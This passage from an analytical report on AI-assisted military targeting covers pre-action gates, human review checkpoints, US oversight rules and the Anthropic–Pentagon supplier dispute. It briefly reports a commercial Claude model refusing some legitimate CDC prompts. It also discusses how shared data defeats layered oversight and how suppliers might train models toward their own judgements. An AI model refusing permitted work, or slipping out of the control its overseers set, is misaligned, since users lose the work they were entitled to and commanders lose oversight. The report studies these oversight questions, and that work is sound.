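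Misra and colleagues warn that a confident wrong recommendation can feed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, while operators may ignore a correct one that comes with low confidence. They want evaluators to report calibration as a main result, but not to use it in the pass-or-fail decision on any single output. *TRW* goes further, requiring adequate calibration for the class of action before clearing anything with high consequences. That seems the better rule for targeting, provided somebody repeats the measurement when the terrain or the mix of vehicles changes. In *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, Seck (2026) has software compute signals from each step of the model's reasoning instead of relying on the model's own confidence figure, though those signals also need calibrating.

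### Scores and gates

Suppose the check scores four conditions from 0 to 1: 0.95 for confidence, 0.90 for agreement between sources, 0.99 for provenance and 0.20 for freshness of data. If the freshness score falls linearly from 1 for a new image to 0 at 90 days, the image is 72 days old.

A score averages the values and compares the result with a threshold. Here the average is 0.76, which passes a threshold of 0.75. Freshness could drop to 0.16 and the output would still pass, because the other three values make up for it. A gate sets a minimum for each condition. With a minimum of 0.50, the output fails on freshness, however high its other values are. The gate gives the sensible result, because a 72-day-old picture does not help anyone find a vehicle today, even with perfect proof of where it came from.

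Lavi (2026), in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, formally distinguishes what he calls the Right-to-Act protocol from a scoring system. In the protocol, each required condition Cᵢ returns 1 if a proposed decision a meets it and 0 if it does not. The protocol allows a only if every Cᵢ(a) equals 1. Otherwise the result is "non-action", which can mean deferring the decision, escalating it or requesting information. A scoring system multiplies each signal by a weight, adds the products and allows the decision if the sum reaches a threshold θ. Lavi proves that the two are not equivalent, because a decision that fails one required condition can still reach θ if its other signals are strong enough.

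The proof works only if the other signals can reach θ without the failed one. A designer can prevent this by raising the threshold. With four equally weighted values, requiring an average of at least 0.875 ensures that none is below 0.50, because three values of 1 and one of 0.50 average 0.875. But this threshold also rejects an output that scores 0.80 on all four conditions, which passes the gate easily. Lavi accepts that a score with hard constraints can work like a gate, because the constraints make it one.

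Lavi's example is an online platform deciding whether to suspend an account. Automated flags, similarity to known abuse, model confidence and past activity are all high, so a scoring system would suspend the account. But nobody has verified the context, and the cause might be a hacked device or false reports from a group of users, so the protocol escalates the case or requests information. Lavi invented the case to show the two systems producing different results. He ran no experiment, and he leaves most of the work, deciding what the conditions should be, to each field.

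Gates can reject sound outputs, a drawback the proof does not address. If each of six conditions independently rejects 5% of sound outputs, the gate rejects about 26% of them. A gate also has a sharp cutoff, so on the freshness scale above, an image passes at 44 days and fails at 46. Designers can reduce both problems by using gates only for the few indispensable conditions and a score to rank the outputs that pass.

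### What the other 2026 designs specify, and what their authors tested

Misra and colleagues give an output an overall score only if it passes five hard gates: a complete record, valid evidence, enough understanding of the hazard to justify the action, permission for the action, and acceptable physical consequences over a period that the model cannot shorten. An output that fails any gate gets no score, rather than a score of zero, so it is never ranked. "Verify", "hold" and "escalate" count as proper answers when evidence or authority is insufficient.

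The framework also separates diagnosis from action. A model can correctly identify a launcher and still recommend an inadmissible strike, or fail to identify an object and rightly recommend another look. The first release of *ADMITBench* covers a cooled chemical reactor and a distillation column. In one of the column cases, the model lacks the authority to act, so it must escalate. Misra and colleagues published the evaluator and the two plant profiles but no results for any model.

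The most detailed specification is the execution-boundary profile EBL-Core, by Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*. It covers the last point at which software can still refuse an action that an AI system has proposed. At its centre is an adjudication function:

Γ_K(P, I, x, Ev, Ctx, t) → (d, r, π)

- Γ is the procedure that decides, and K is the root policy, the set of rules that nobody lower down may loosen.
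- P is the operational policy, which can add restrictions.
- I is the intent, a structured statement of what someone with authority asked for.
- x is the candidate, one exact action with every detail filled in.
- Ev is the evidence, Ctx the relevant circumstances, and t the time of the decision.
- d is the decision, either allow or deny; r is the reason code; and π is a derivation that another program can check step by step.

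The function returns "allow" only if the inputs are well formed, the candidate stays within the intent, both policies permit it, and all the evidence either policy requires is valid. Unknown, missing, expired or conflicting evidence leads to "deny". If several things are wrong, a fixed order determines the main reason for denial, starting with malformed input.

After an "allow" result, the action still needs a separate, single-use grant, and software tests the conditions again when the grant is used. In the worked example, a treasury may send up to 10,000 units of a digital currency to a recipient called Alice. A transfer of 7,500 passes, but changing the recipient to Bob voids the approval. In targeting, moving the aim point from the vehicle to the shed would create a new candidate and require a new check, as would fresh evidence that the vehicle had left.

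Wu and colleagues, who work for a security company, tested a small program for money transfers. All 34 fixed cases and all 15 checks on grants and altered records gave the specified result. In each of 100 trials, 32 simultaneous requests tried to use the same grant, and exactly one succeeded. In an earlier run, the deciding program and the verifying program had classified an empty target field differently, which the researchers then fixed. The tests show that the program follows its own rules, but they do not measure whether those rules would stop a bad transfer. A version for physical devices is still to come.

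Seck did measure decisions, on 11 appeals against refusals by health insurers. By his count, his system, Cognitive Core, decided 10 correctly, while two standard agent designs decided six and five correctly. He gives more weight to the number of wrong decisions that took effect without being flagged for human review. The standard designs let through five or six, while Cognitive Core let through none because it sent its errors to a person first. Eleven cases are very few, and a system that sent every case to a person would do equally well on that measure.

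### Blocking, warning and override

A check that finds a 72-day-old image can either stop the nomination or warn the officer and let them continue. Seck makes the same distinction between systems whose output people can override and systems that cannot act until a person has decided. Warnings are easy to add and let work continue, but people learn to click through them, and staff reportedly bypassed warnings about old data before the strike on the school in Minab.

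Blocking an output can also be dangerous, because a real launcher may fire while the software waits for a time stamp. Wei and Shu note that a system that always stops when a model is unavailable may be safer than one that always continues, but it leaves the force with nothing to fall back on. If blocks are frequent and usually wrong, officers will also look for a way around them, and blocking a quarter of sound outputs would be enough to make them do so.

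The Joint Staff chose a middle course for imagery. The joint force commander, or someone formally designated, may extend the limit from 90 to 180 days, but only if intelligence shows no sign of change in the civilian objects around the target. This condition is the weak part of the rule, because intelligence will also show no sign of change if nobody has looked.

Wu and colleagues' two policies suggest how to divide the power to override. If the root policy set a limit of 90 days, a local headquarters could shorten it to 30 but not extend it to 120. *TRW* also distinguishes actions by their consequences. A reversible step, such as a probe, may go ahead without the commander's authority, but sending a rescue boat requires it. A military version might let an analyst override a block to send a drone for another look, require a commander to override one to nominate the target, and log both kinds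 of override.

On balance, blocking suits problems that a reviewer cannot judge from the screen and that someone can fix quickly, such as a missing date or the wrong model version. It also suits a match with the no-strike list, where a mistake can kill people. A warning is more defensible for moderate confidence, which the reviewer can weigh against the picture.

### Faults that the check's own data share

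Suppose an army turned one of its barracks into a clinic two years ago, but the American intelligence database still lists the building as a barracks. According to the Joint Staff, a command can begin its no-strike list by searching that database for the category codes of protected places. The clinic has the wrong code, so the search misses it. Analysts who develop targets use the same codes, so they see the building as a military site. When software compares the target with the no-strike list, it finds no match and reports a pass.

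The instruction has safeguards against bad entries. Commands must compare the target and no-strike lists whenever either changes, and the Defense Intelligence Agency checks for wrong coordinates, duplicate numbers, mismatched names and incorrect codes. But two lists with the same mistake will match, and an outdated code can't be distinguished from a correct one without outside information. The rule on recent imagery may not help either. According to a footnote, it sets no standard for refreshing the database, so an entry can pair a new photograph with an old label, and a clinic may look much like a barracks from above.

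Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their design has the same limit. "Valid" means that a record met the stated requirement, but the program cannot determine whether the sensor was accurate or the provider honest. Applying more rules to the same database will not solve this. The check needs at least one source that does not derive from that database, such as an aid organisation's list of clinics or a recent report from someone who has seen the building.

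An output can pass all of these tests and still be wrong. The timber lorry could pass with a fresh image, a clean history, no protected site nearby, an approved model and a calibrated score of 0.83. At that score, about 17 in every 100 such vehicles are not launchers, and the tests do not identify which ones.

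## Human checkpoints and the people authorised to decide

If 17 in every 100 vehicles with that score are not launchers, people have to identify those 17. American doctrine gives them several chances to do so before a strike, during target vetting, validation, collateral damage estimation, legal advice and approval. But only some of the people involved can stop the strike, and even fewer are able to notice that the supposed launcher is a timber lorry.

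### The reviews before a strike

| Review | Who does it | What they see | What they can refuse | What sends a case higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Intelligence agencies outside the command | The target's folder, plus their own intelligence | Nothing, but they can dispute the identification | A dispute, which the commander has to settle |
| Validation | A board or similar body at the headquarters | The folder, the commander's guidance and the rules of engagement | The target, or a strike without restrictions | A target that the rules reserve for a higher commander |
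| Collateral damage estimation | A trained analyst | Imagery, nearby buildings and the proposed weapon | Nothing; they report the expected harm | Expected harm above this commander's limit |
| Legal advice | A military lawyer | The folder, the damage estimate and the rules of engagement | Nothing, but they can advise that a strike would be unlawful | Doubt about the law or the commander's authority |
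| Approval | The commander or a delegate | A prioritised list, or one proposed strike | The strike, its timing or the weapon | A target outside their authority |

Vetting comes closest to checking whether the vehicle is a launcher. The agencies compare the folder with intelligence that the command may not have, such as an older photograph of the same vehicle loaded with logs. But vetting is optional, and a confident analyst might not think the vehicle needs it.

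The Joint Staff's method for the damage estimate has five levels. The analyst first draws a hazard area around the target and looks for civilian or protected buildings inside it. If there are none, the analyst can stop. If there is a farmhouse, the analyst moves up a level and repeats the check with more detail about the weapon, its fuse and the direction of attack, which may shrink the area enough to exclude the farmhouse. If no available choice excludes it, the analyst reaches the fifth level and estimates how many people the strike would kill or injure. The rules of engagement then determine which commander may accept that number. A few cases, which doctrine calls sensitive targets, can go up to the defense secretary or the president.

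The method leaves out people who are only passing through, such as drivers on a nearby road, so a low estimate for the farm would not account for a school bus that stops there later. The analyst also needs a positive identification before starting and will probably take it from the folder. Similarly, the lawyer can advise on whether a strike on a launcher at that spot would be lawful, but has no special way of finding out whether it is a launcher.

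NATO's targeting cycle has similar phases, but more than one government has a say. The North Atlantic Council, where member states decide by consensus, approves the broad categories of target that commanders may attack. Each state also has a representative in the headquarters, the "red card holder", who checks proposed targets against national law and policy and can keep that state's forces out of a strike. British forces use this arrangement in coalitions too, and cases beyond the holder's authority go to London. The holder can stop British aircraft from carrying out a strike, but another country's aircraft may still do so.

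### Delegated authority and how long an approval lasts

No commander can personally approve every strike in a large campaign, so American commanders delegate engagement authority, the power to order an attack. They normally limit it by type of target, area, weapon and expected civilian harm. For the launcher under the trees, a duty officer might hold authority to strike mobile launchers in open country as long as the estimated civilian harm is zero. This makes the duty officer an authorised actor in Wei and Shu's sense, unlike the analyst who labelled the vehicle or the contractor who maintains the software. If a school bus stops beside the launcher, the strike falls outside the duty officer's authority, and the officer has to refer it to a higher authority even if they think it is worthwhile.

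An approval also depends on facts that may not last. The clearest American rule about this is in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. An autonomous weapon must complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended, or else end the engagement or get further input from an operator. Approval to attack a launcher in one valley before noon would not cover an attack in the next valley, or an attack that afternoon. The directive has no matching rule for a recommendation on an officer's screen, although the officer's information goes out of date just as quickly.

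A change of target should void an approval at once, as a change of recipient does for the money transfers in Wu and colleagues' paper. New information should void it when it contradicts something the approver relied on. A second radio intercept from the same grid square might not void the approval, but a picture showing logs on the trailer would.

Elapsed time is harder to handle because no single limit suits every target. Suppose launchers stay at a site for two hours on average and are equally likely to leave at any minute. The probability that one is still there t minutes after the last sighting is then e^(−t/120), or about 78% after half an hour. A commander who wants at least a 90% chance that it is still there has to strike or look again within 120 × ln(1/0.9) minutes, or just under 13. A bridge will still be there next month, but the traffic on it changes constantly. An approval should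 therefore last only as long as the shortest-lived fact it relies on, though a live video feed can keep renewing it. If the limit is very short, an officer who has to renew the same approval every ten minutes may stop reading it.

### What a reviewer needs

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a general framework for human oversight, which grew out of a seminar of researchers in computing, psychology, law and related fields. It defines oversight as the work of people explicitly assigned to monitor an AI system and intervene when necessary. Oversight succeeds if it reduces harm, so a signature that never prevents a bad strike would fail by this standard. Reviewers need relevant knowledge, enough time, clear responsibilities, the understanding to see that something is wrong and the control to act on it. Badly designed oversight can make people responsible for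 preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. The framework is conceptual and not specifically military, but it fits a targeting cell well.

An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes a case that falls short on nearly all of these conditions. At 2.47 am, an Australian commander receives a recommendation with a confidence of 0.94 from a coalition partner's model. The partner's intelligence staff, none of whom the commander has met, have spent sixteen hours studying the target. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. With no procedure to follow, the commander asks the legal officer whether they are working to the partner's standard or their own, makes up a question to test the partner's analysts, and authorises the strike. The strike goes well, and the commander thinks about the decision for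 six months afterwards.

The commander has full formal authority but little ability to check the recommendation. Sixteen hours of work have been reduced to one recommendation and one number, and ninety seconds is not enough time to open the file and find the weak point in it. Training might have helped the commander choose a better question, but there would still have been no time for a complicated answer.

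The Cove proposes several procedures that units could try. In one, the operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence, the model's name and a flag for the data's source, and the commander acknowledges each before authorising anything. This would at least stop the commander from overlooking that the model is new or belongs to somebody else, but it would not show whether a confidence score of 0.94 is reliable. In another, the legal officer works through five questions. The first is whether the evidence identifies a lawful target independently of the AI, and the last is what the commander would ask with ten more seconds. Both are good questions, but asking five in 30 seconds leaves six seconds for each, so the procedure would work much better if the legal officer could also pause the countdown.

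Access to evidence should mean access to the original material. A lawyer who can open only the software's summary of a report can check whether the summary supports a strike, but not whether it left out a mention of a farm. Reviewers also need the right expertise for their checkpoint. An imagery analyst may recognise a timber lorry immediately but not know whether a restriction applies, while a lawyer may have the opposite strengths.

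Reviewers can have the formal power to refuse and still find it hard to use. If approval takes one click but refusal requires a written explanation and a call to a senior officer, reviewers have a reason to approve doubtful cases even if nobody tells them to. The effect may be worse if their superiors count strikes per shift. The Cove article, whose writer has "been in the room", ends by reminding readers that they can say no. A command could make refusal easier by requiring the same short explanation for either decision, and by keeping refusals out of performance reports unless they were careless.

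It could also test its checkpoints in an exercise. Staff could plant timber lorries among the launchers and count how many the reviewers catch. The result would be more informative than the refusal rate from real operations, because the staff would know which refusals were right.

### Three checkpoints and one wrong record

Suppose three checkpoints each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, the share of errors that gets through all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. Out of 1,000 mislabelled vehicles, eight would reach the strike. Now suppose the reviewers at all three checkpoints rely on the same record, and a flaw in that record hides 20% of the errors. They all miss the same 20%, so 200 of the 1,000 vehicles get through, as many as with a single reviewer.

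Real checkpoints probably fall somewhere in between. Let s be the share of errors that the common record hides from everyone, and m the share of the remaining errors that each reviewer misses independently. With n reviewers, the share that gets through is:

s + (1 − s) × mⁿ

If s is 10% and m is about 11%, each reviewer again misses 20% of errors overall. Three reviewers using the same record let through about 101 errors in 1,000. Adding a fourth who uses that record reduces this only to about 100, because all four miss the same 10%. Switching one of the original three to a separate source helps far more. If that reviewer still misses 20% of errors of every kind, only about 22 in 1,000 get through.

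The Cove suggests a "second pair of eyes" for strikes above a certain level of risk, with each unit specifying the second person's rank, role and maximum delay. Given the arithmetic above, the unit should also specify what that person looks at. A junior analyst with a new drone image might be more useful than a colonel who reads the same folder as the major, because the colonel adds authority but no new information.

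Software can also make several checkpoints depend on one source without anyone intending it. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes an illustrative case in which the same system ranks the targets, gives their sources, estimates the collateral damage and proposes the weapons. An analyst, a lawyer and a commander then weigh its output. Before such systems, a mistaken label and a mistaken damage estimate would usually have come from different people. Here, one wrong assumption about a site could produce both. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, says that the mix of expertise on a planning staff has built-in checks and balances, whereas it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached its answer.

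Human staffs do not guarantee independence either. Officers who have worked together for months may share the same assumptions, and a validation board reads one analyst's folder whether or not software helped write it. People have the advantage that a commander can send one of them to look somewhere else.

### Directive 3000.09 and the gap around decision support

Directive 3000.09, the best-known American rule on human judgement, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it doesn't define that phrase. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 version, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

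The directive constrains autonomous weapons mainly through procedure. Three senior officials must approve a weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. If a later version has substantially different algorithms, targets or operating conditions, it needs both approvals again. Some weapons are exempt from this senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons and operator-supervised defences that shoot down incoming attacks on a base or ship. All weapons the directive covers need realistic testing, and their screens must clearly show which actions the operator performs and which the machine performs.

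The directive applies only to weapon systems. Maven recommends targets but does not fire weapons, so on an ordinary reading it is not covered by the directive's testing rules or its requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment". Rosen and Anderson-Samways consider this a serious omission because decision-support software narrows the choices before the human sees them. They want the Pentagon to extend the directive to such software, name one accountable person for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets, and require careful human review of every such target at every stage of the targeting cycle.

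That last demand would take a lot of people. If each of 2,000 targets went through five 30-minute reviews, the work would take 5,000 hours. To finish in 96 hours with everyone on 12-hour shifts, a headquarters would need about 104 reviewers. In the exercises Probasco studied, a cell of 20 matched a much larger one, but a cell that size would have less than six minutes for each review. Staff could do much of the work before a war, at least for buildings. So the proposal is feasible, but it would undo much of the reduction in staff that makes the software attractive.

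CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* instead proposes treating the software that fuses data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. This would close the gap in the wording but may have less effect than it seems. As long as a person chose each target, the Pentagon could probably class the software as semi-autonomous, which would exempt it from senior review. The rules on testing and clear interfaces would still apply, and they may matter more than senior review to the officer at the screen.

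### British, NATO and Australian wording

The Cove compares the American phrase with those used by US allies. Britain's main policy on AI in defence calls for "appropriate human oversight", and related British documents refer to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and require clear human responsibility. In September 2025, 42 states, not including Australia, supported "meaningful human control" in a joint statement at the international talks on autonomous weapons.

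None of these phrases specifies how many minutes the commander at 2.47 should spend or what to open. "Oversight" may suggest somebody watching a system, and "judgment" somebody making a decision, but either could describe a careful review or a quick click. The Cove treats the American, British and NATO versions as related phrases that rest on the same law of war but imply different procedures, training and records.

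Australia's March 2026 policy requires lawfulness, adherence to values-based principles and proportionate controls. The Cove argues that this does not yet give an officer a standard for making a strike decision, and that in practice Australian commanders work to whatever standard the partner has built into the tool. The fourth question in its legal script is therefore whether Australian rules of engagement permit the strike regardless of the partner's standard. The Cove also raises the possibility of a new legal review whenever someone updates, retrains or replaces the model in a decision-support system. Directive 3000.09 already requires a new review of autonomous weapons after substantial changes. An update can change the behaviour of software that recommends targets just as much, so there is no good reason to review it less strictly.

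### Attempts to change the American rules in 2026

Parts of the 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 may already be out of date. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. The memorandum calls for AI that respects the chain of command but doesn't specify any checkpoint. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate*, an opinion article published in the week of the deadline, argued that a better definition of autonomous weapons would not be enough to preserve that chain.

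The US Senate Armed Services Committee wants to use the 2027 defence authorisation bill to write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and say more about what it involves (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. A central register would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The near misses could be the most useful entries for judging checkpoints, because they may include errors that a reviewer caught in time. The bill would also give more work to the Pentagon's operational testing office, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

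The House committee's bill is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon, but it deals more directly with Maven. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it would have the Pentagon write guidelines for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, including target development and the choice of weapons. Clark called this a "big change". William Bender, a retired general and former Air Force chief information officer, also favours congressional oversight, but worries that lawmakers would be slow to loosen the restrictions as the software improved. His worry has some basis, since more than ten years passed between the first version of Directive 3000.09 and the 2023 revision.

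Cooper and Burke (2026) noted in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that the full House and the Senate committee had each passed a version by 15 October. Neither was law yet, and negotiators could still drop or weaken any of these provisions. The best result for checkpoints would combine the House's coverage of decision support with the Senate's detail. In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Ramming Chappell (2026) welcomed the activity in Congress but found that important gaps in the protection of civilians remained.

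The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House, took up the subject again at a hearing on 16 September. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university. It lists no serving Pentagon official, who might have been able to say how long reviewers spend on a target and how often they reject one. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reported the witnesses' warning that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control.

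*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* found that the core guidance for the Pentagon's software acquisition pathway, its standard route for buying software, does not include controls for human oversight. Such controls exist, but mostly in supplementary documents, and each programme office has to work out for itself how to apply them. One office could follow the pathway and buy a screen that lets a reviewer open the original image and reject the label, while another could follow it and buy a list with an "approve" button. A reviewer using the list would find it very hard to notice a wrong label.

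## State control and supplier control of the limits

A reviewer may have the original image, half an hour and full authority to refuse, and still consider only the options a company's model offers. Suppose an officer asks a language model how to deal with the launcher, and the supplier has trained the model never to suggest a strike. The model offers a drone patrol or a roadblock, and the officer weighs them carefully and picks one. Nobody in the chain of command decided to exclude a strike, whether or not excluding it was wise. A human reviewed the options, but sovereign review would also require the state to control the rules, the software and the staff.

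### Six elements and five routes

Wei and Shu define decision sovereignty as a state's authoritative control over six elements of a decision that AI supports.

| Element | What the state controls | Example for the launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Which outputs may inform which actions | A model's summary may help to open a folder but may not count as proof of identity |
| Routing | Which model gets a task, what replaces it, who reviews the result | Two vision models examine the shed, and a senior analyst settles any disagreement |
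| Version | When to upgrade, replace, freeze or restore a model | The command keeps its tested version until the campaign ends |
| Constraint | Refusals, escalation thresholds and permitted uses | The state decides whether a model may propose strikes at all |
| Audit | Logs, sources and records for later review | Investigators can recover the list of vehicles below the cut-off |
| Action | Final approval | An officer with delegated authority approves the strike |

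Arguments about human control are mostly about final approval, the last row of the table. A state can have secure control over final approval and little say over the other five elements. In the roadblock example, the officer has final approval, but the supplier now sets some of the constraints.

Wei and Shu also describe five ways a supplier can shape military decisions without formal authority or bad intentions. One is "policy injection", in which the supplier builds restrictions into the model or its terms of service. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), from a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon, describes a civilian case. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the general commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners dealt with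 the problem. A targeting cell could have the same trouble if it asked a commercial model about explosives.

"Version drift" happens when the supplier changes the model or the conditions of access. A new version might score the long vehicle at 0.78 instead of 0.83, putting it below the 0.80 cut-off even though nobody at headquarters had changed a rule. "Withdrawal leverage" comes from the supplier's ability to suspend, narrow, delay or reprice its service. A headquarters that has built its work around one model has little bargaining power if the contract comes up for renewal mid-campaign.

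"Audit asymmetry" means the supplier knows more than the user about why the system behaved as it did. If a summary omits the sentence saying that the shed belongs to a farm, an investigator may be unable to tell whether a filter removed it or the model left it out. In the slowest route, which Wei and Shu call "normative drift through convenience", staff adjust their expectations to the product. If the software has a box for reasons to strike but none for reasons to wait, analysts may eventually stop collecting reasons to wait.

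### What independence from a supplier costs

Version pinning means running one tested version of a model until the state chooses to change it. This prevents unwanted drift, but only if the state holds a copy of the model or has a contract that obliges the supplier to keep that version running. A pinned model also becomes outdated. For example, a vision model that finds 90 of every 100 launchers might find only 60 after the enemy changes its camouflage netting.

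Rollback means returning to an earlier version of a model after a bad upgrade. It brings back the earlier version's known faults, and it is possible only if the state has kept the old software, suitable hardware and the right to use both. Rollback restores only the model, so if the faulty version put 25 timber lorries into target folders during its week in service, they stay there until somebody uses the logs to find and remove them.

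The common output format in Wei and Shu's design lets a new supplier's model take over without a rebuild. The format takes engineering work, and it can make different models' outputs look equivalent when they are not. A "score" of 0.83 from one model may not mean the same as 0.83 from another unless engineers have calibrated both. A common format also drops any information it has no field for, such as a note that the "launcher" might be a trailer.

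A model is replaceable in practice only if staff have already tested a substitute, cleared it for classified work and learned to use it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's top-secret facility clearance took 18 months of vetting, whereas the Pentagon's later order to remove the company's products allowed 180 days. A force that waits for a dispute before looking for a substitute may be too late, unless another supplier already has clearance. Removal affects contractors as well, and trade associations told the court that their members needed to re-engineer products to keep their Pentagon contracts.

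A degraded mode is a way to keep working with reduced capability when no approved model is available. Suppose the vision model fails on a morning with 3,000 vehicles to examine. At two minutes each, people would need 100 hours, or nine analysts on 12-hour shifts. If the model were working, it would send them only 40 vehicles, which would take 80 minutes. The army has to employ those nine analysts and keep them in practice even while the model works. Examining only the area near friendly troops would be cheaper, but the army would miss launchers elsewhere.

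Wei and Shu accept that a state probably can't eliminate its dependence on commercial suppliers. They give no costs for these measures. If money is short, a rehearsed degraded mode may be the best purchase, since it also helps when an enemy cuts the network and no supplier's model can be reached.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used a dedicated version, Claude Gov. By January 2026 the terms of use allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, during talks about a new deployment, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

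Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the limit on lethal autonomous warfare by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for it, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI allows forms of it that lawmakers had not anticipated. In a public statement on 26 February 2026, he accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and said that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. But he wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

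Two days earlier, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" at a meeting with Amodei. He also said that other vendors would never hold a veto over his department, and gave the company until 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats seem inconsistent, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to national security.

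When the deadline came, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and announced that military contractors could not do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he signed the formal determination, which rested on two laws.

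Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, wrote in a memorandum that Anthropic had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". In a later declaration, he traced this to a December 2025 meeting where, he said, Anthropic's leaders told him that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to a red line. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

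If Michael's account of the meeting is accurate, though, the exception was more intrusive than the ban. An exception by telephone makes one of the supplier's employees an authoriser of an individual operation, a role that a fixed ban doesn't give the supplier. The two sides could have avoided this by agreeing in advance on a written procedure for changing the ban.

Michael also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during fighting. He cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. Evidence in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California contradicted the technical part of the warning. Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. It also has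 no technical means of enforcing its usage policy. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which seems inconsistent with a fear of sabotage.

The government then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly train future versions to reflect its own moral judgements. This risk is real, and is a form of version drift. But Lin pointed out that many defence software vendors could do something similar, and she read the government's filing as conceding that signing the contract would not have removed the risk. A supplier's promise to allow all lawful uses doesn't establish how its next model will behave. The Pentagon and its cloud providers get better evidence by testing each new Claude model before use, though tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations.

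### Two courts and a pending petition

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She held that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She also held that the first law, section 3252, which concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, did not fit a company that openly insisted on contract terms. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

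The challenge to the designation under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, went to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April that court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military procurement during a war.

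Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the court upheld the exclusion of Claude by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 law covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever their motive, and he accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions". Anthropic argued that it had no kill switch. Katsas answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot use systems "trapped in amber". Pinning a model version therefore protects an army only temporarily, because an army that wants better models must rely on its supplier again at each upgrade.

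The majority also disagreed with Lin about the government's motive. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the passage in which Katsas notes that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, and that the Pentagon acted only after the company refused a contract term. Lin had drawn the opposite conclusion from that sequence, partly because the usage restrictions had also been in place for two years without any complaint about supply-chain risk.

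Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the 2018 law as aimed at deceptive, subversive acts. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) supports her position. That is expected, since CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in court, but her concern is reasonable. If openly enforcing a contract term counts as manipulation, a supplier takes a considerable risk by insisting on any restriction the Pentagon dislikes.

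On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The exclusion under the 2018 law stands until the court acts.

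### Eight suppliers instead of one

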